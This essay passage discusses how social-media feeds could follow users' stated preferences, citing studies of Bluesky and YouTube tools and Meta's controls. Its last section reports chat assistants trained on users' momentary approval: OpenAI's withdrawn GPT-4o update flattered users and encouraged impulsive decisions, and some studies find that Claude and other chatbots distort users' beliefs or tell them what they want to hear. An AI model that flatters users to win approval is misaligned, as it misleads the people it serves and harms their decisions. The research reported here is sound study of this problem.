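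A language model lets people be more specific. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Princeton for the social network Bluesky. A user writes what she wants to see, and the language model turns her description into a list of sources and criteria. It then scores posts against the criteria, which she can edit. Fifteen people used the system to make 36 feeds, and for 15 of the feeds they asked it to filter something out. One participant was glad to be able to like or reply to a post without worrying that the feed would bring more of the same.

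Seven judges compared samples of posts with the participants' instructions and rated 70 percent of the posts relevant. But the feeds took more effort than participants were used to. Some kept improving their feeds, while five made few changes once the feed seemed good enough.

On an ordinary platform, users' instructions can also lose their effect as the algorithm keeps learning from what they watch. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried to prevent this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest avoiding such clips as a preference. It then adds and removes videos, and steers YouTube's algorithm by simulating how someone with the user's stated preferences would watch.

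Fifteen people tested the extension for ten days. Some used the full version, and the others used one in which they had to update their preferences and realign the feed themselves.

| | Full version | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

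People with the full version therefore watched much more of what they said they wanted, rather than skipping it. The study was small, though, and ten days is too short to show whether people would keep responding to the prompts.

Companies that earn money from attention may be reluctant to give users this much control. El Malki and colleagues cite experiments in which Meta made its feeds more chronological, and people spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. Those figures don't show whether people lost something they valued or avoided spending time they would have regretted.

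### When stated preferences mislead

What people ask for can also be a poor guide to what is good for them. Some of El Malki and colleagues' participants struggled to put their preferences into words. One kept seeing posts that promoted tools and disliked them, but couldn't define them well enough to exclude them. Another wanted fewer posts about a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. An instruction may therefore leave out something a person wants because they can't express it or would be embarrassed to.

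Users who tell a feed what to show them later are also predicting what will suit them then. On Sunday morning, the office worker might fill her feed with lectures for the week ahead, much as people in one experiment chose serious films for a later date. If she skips the lectures on Tuesday evening, she may be giving in to temptation, or she may be too tired to learn anything. If she is too tired, her prediction was wrong, and her behaviour corrects the mistake in her instruction.

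People may also ask for too much restraint. In the example where moreish content is more enjoyable, a user who told the company to remove everything that hooks her would cut her utility from 6 to 5. She might well do this if she remembered the video she regretted more clearly than the ones she enjoyed.

Barua and colleagues argue that people often have no clear preference about their feeds until something prompts them to think about it. Their extension supplies such prompts, but a person who accepts a suggestion to avoid video games may have discovered what she wants or may have agreed because the suggestion sounded sensible.

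### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

In October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words, as Trattner explains in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026). Recommendations can change within the same session, but Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals. A user who asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one therefore gives Meta conflicting evidence.

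Trattner wants companies to distinguish between training a feed through behaviour and deliberately correcting it. In his example, a reader looks up an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing her articles about the illness. If she asks it to stop, Trattner thinks the request should hold for its stated duration unless she deliberately changes it, and that she should still be able to search for the topic. A vaguer request to see less of something could still adapt to what she does.

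Feeds have a statistical reason to give such requests more weight than clicks. Suppose someone pauses video game clips for a month because she finds them hard to resist. If one slips through, she watches it 80 percent of the time when she still wants the pause and 95 percent of the time when she has changed her mind. If there was a 10 percent chance beforehand that she had changed her mind, one viewing raises it only to 12 percent, and ten in a row raise it to 38 percent. She asked for the pause because she expected to watch the clips, so watching them is weak evidence that she no longer wants it.

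Asking her would be more informative. If her answer is right nine times out of ten, saying once that she no longer wants the pause raises the chance that this is true from 10 to 50 percent. But she might also cancel the pause on impulse, so the timing matters. A company could let her cancel at any time but apply the change the next day, as the app in the phone experiment did with its limits. She would then be choosing for tomorrow, and present bias has less influence on that choice. The delay would be a nuisance if she had a good reason to change her mind, but she could still search for what she needed.

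Australia has proposed letting people switch off recommendation algorithms, which would avoid the conflict but also remove recommendations they value. In Harvard's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says he is grateful when an algorithm tells him about a new book in his field. He objects when algorithms exploit biases such as a focus on the short term, and calls for a legal right not to be manipulated. Enforcing that right would require evidence that a recommendation had exploited a bias, and clicks alone can't show that.

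### Assistants trained on momentary approval

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, including the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give during a conversation. If the office worker asks an assistant on Tuesday evening whether she deserves a night off, she rates the answer while she wants a nap. She may give a thumbs-up if the assistant says yes, then wish on Wednesday that it hadn't.

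In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company later concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Because it had made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

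Experiments suggest why an assistant that learns from users' approval can learn to flatter them. Myra Cheng and her colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those whose chatbot took their side became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. So return visits, like ratings, could mislead a developer about whether an assistant had helped.

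A 2026 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic comes closer to comparing momentary approval with later judgement. They used a program to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those where Claude wrote a message for the user to send unchanged to a partner. Severe cases were rare. Users rated potentially harmful conversations higher than others, but the ratings were lower than usual when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent its messages.

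This is consistent with people regretting advice they had liked at first, but the researchers compared different conversations rather than the same person's ratings at two times. People may also be more likely to come back and mention what they did if it went badly. A better test would have each user rate the same answer immediately and again a week later.

Later ratings have their own weaknesses. Fewer people would give them, and good advice can turn out badly by chance. They also wouldn't reveal every mistake. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.
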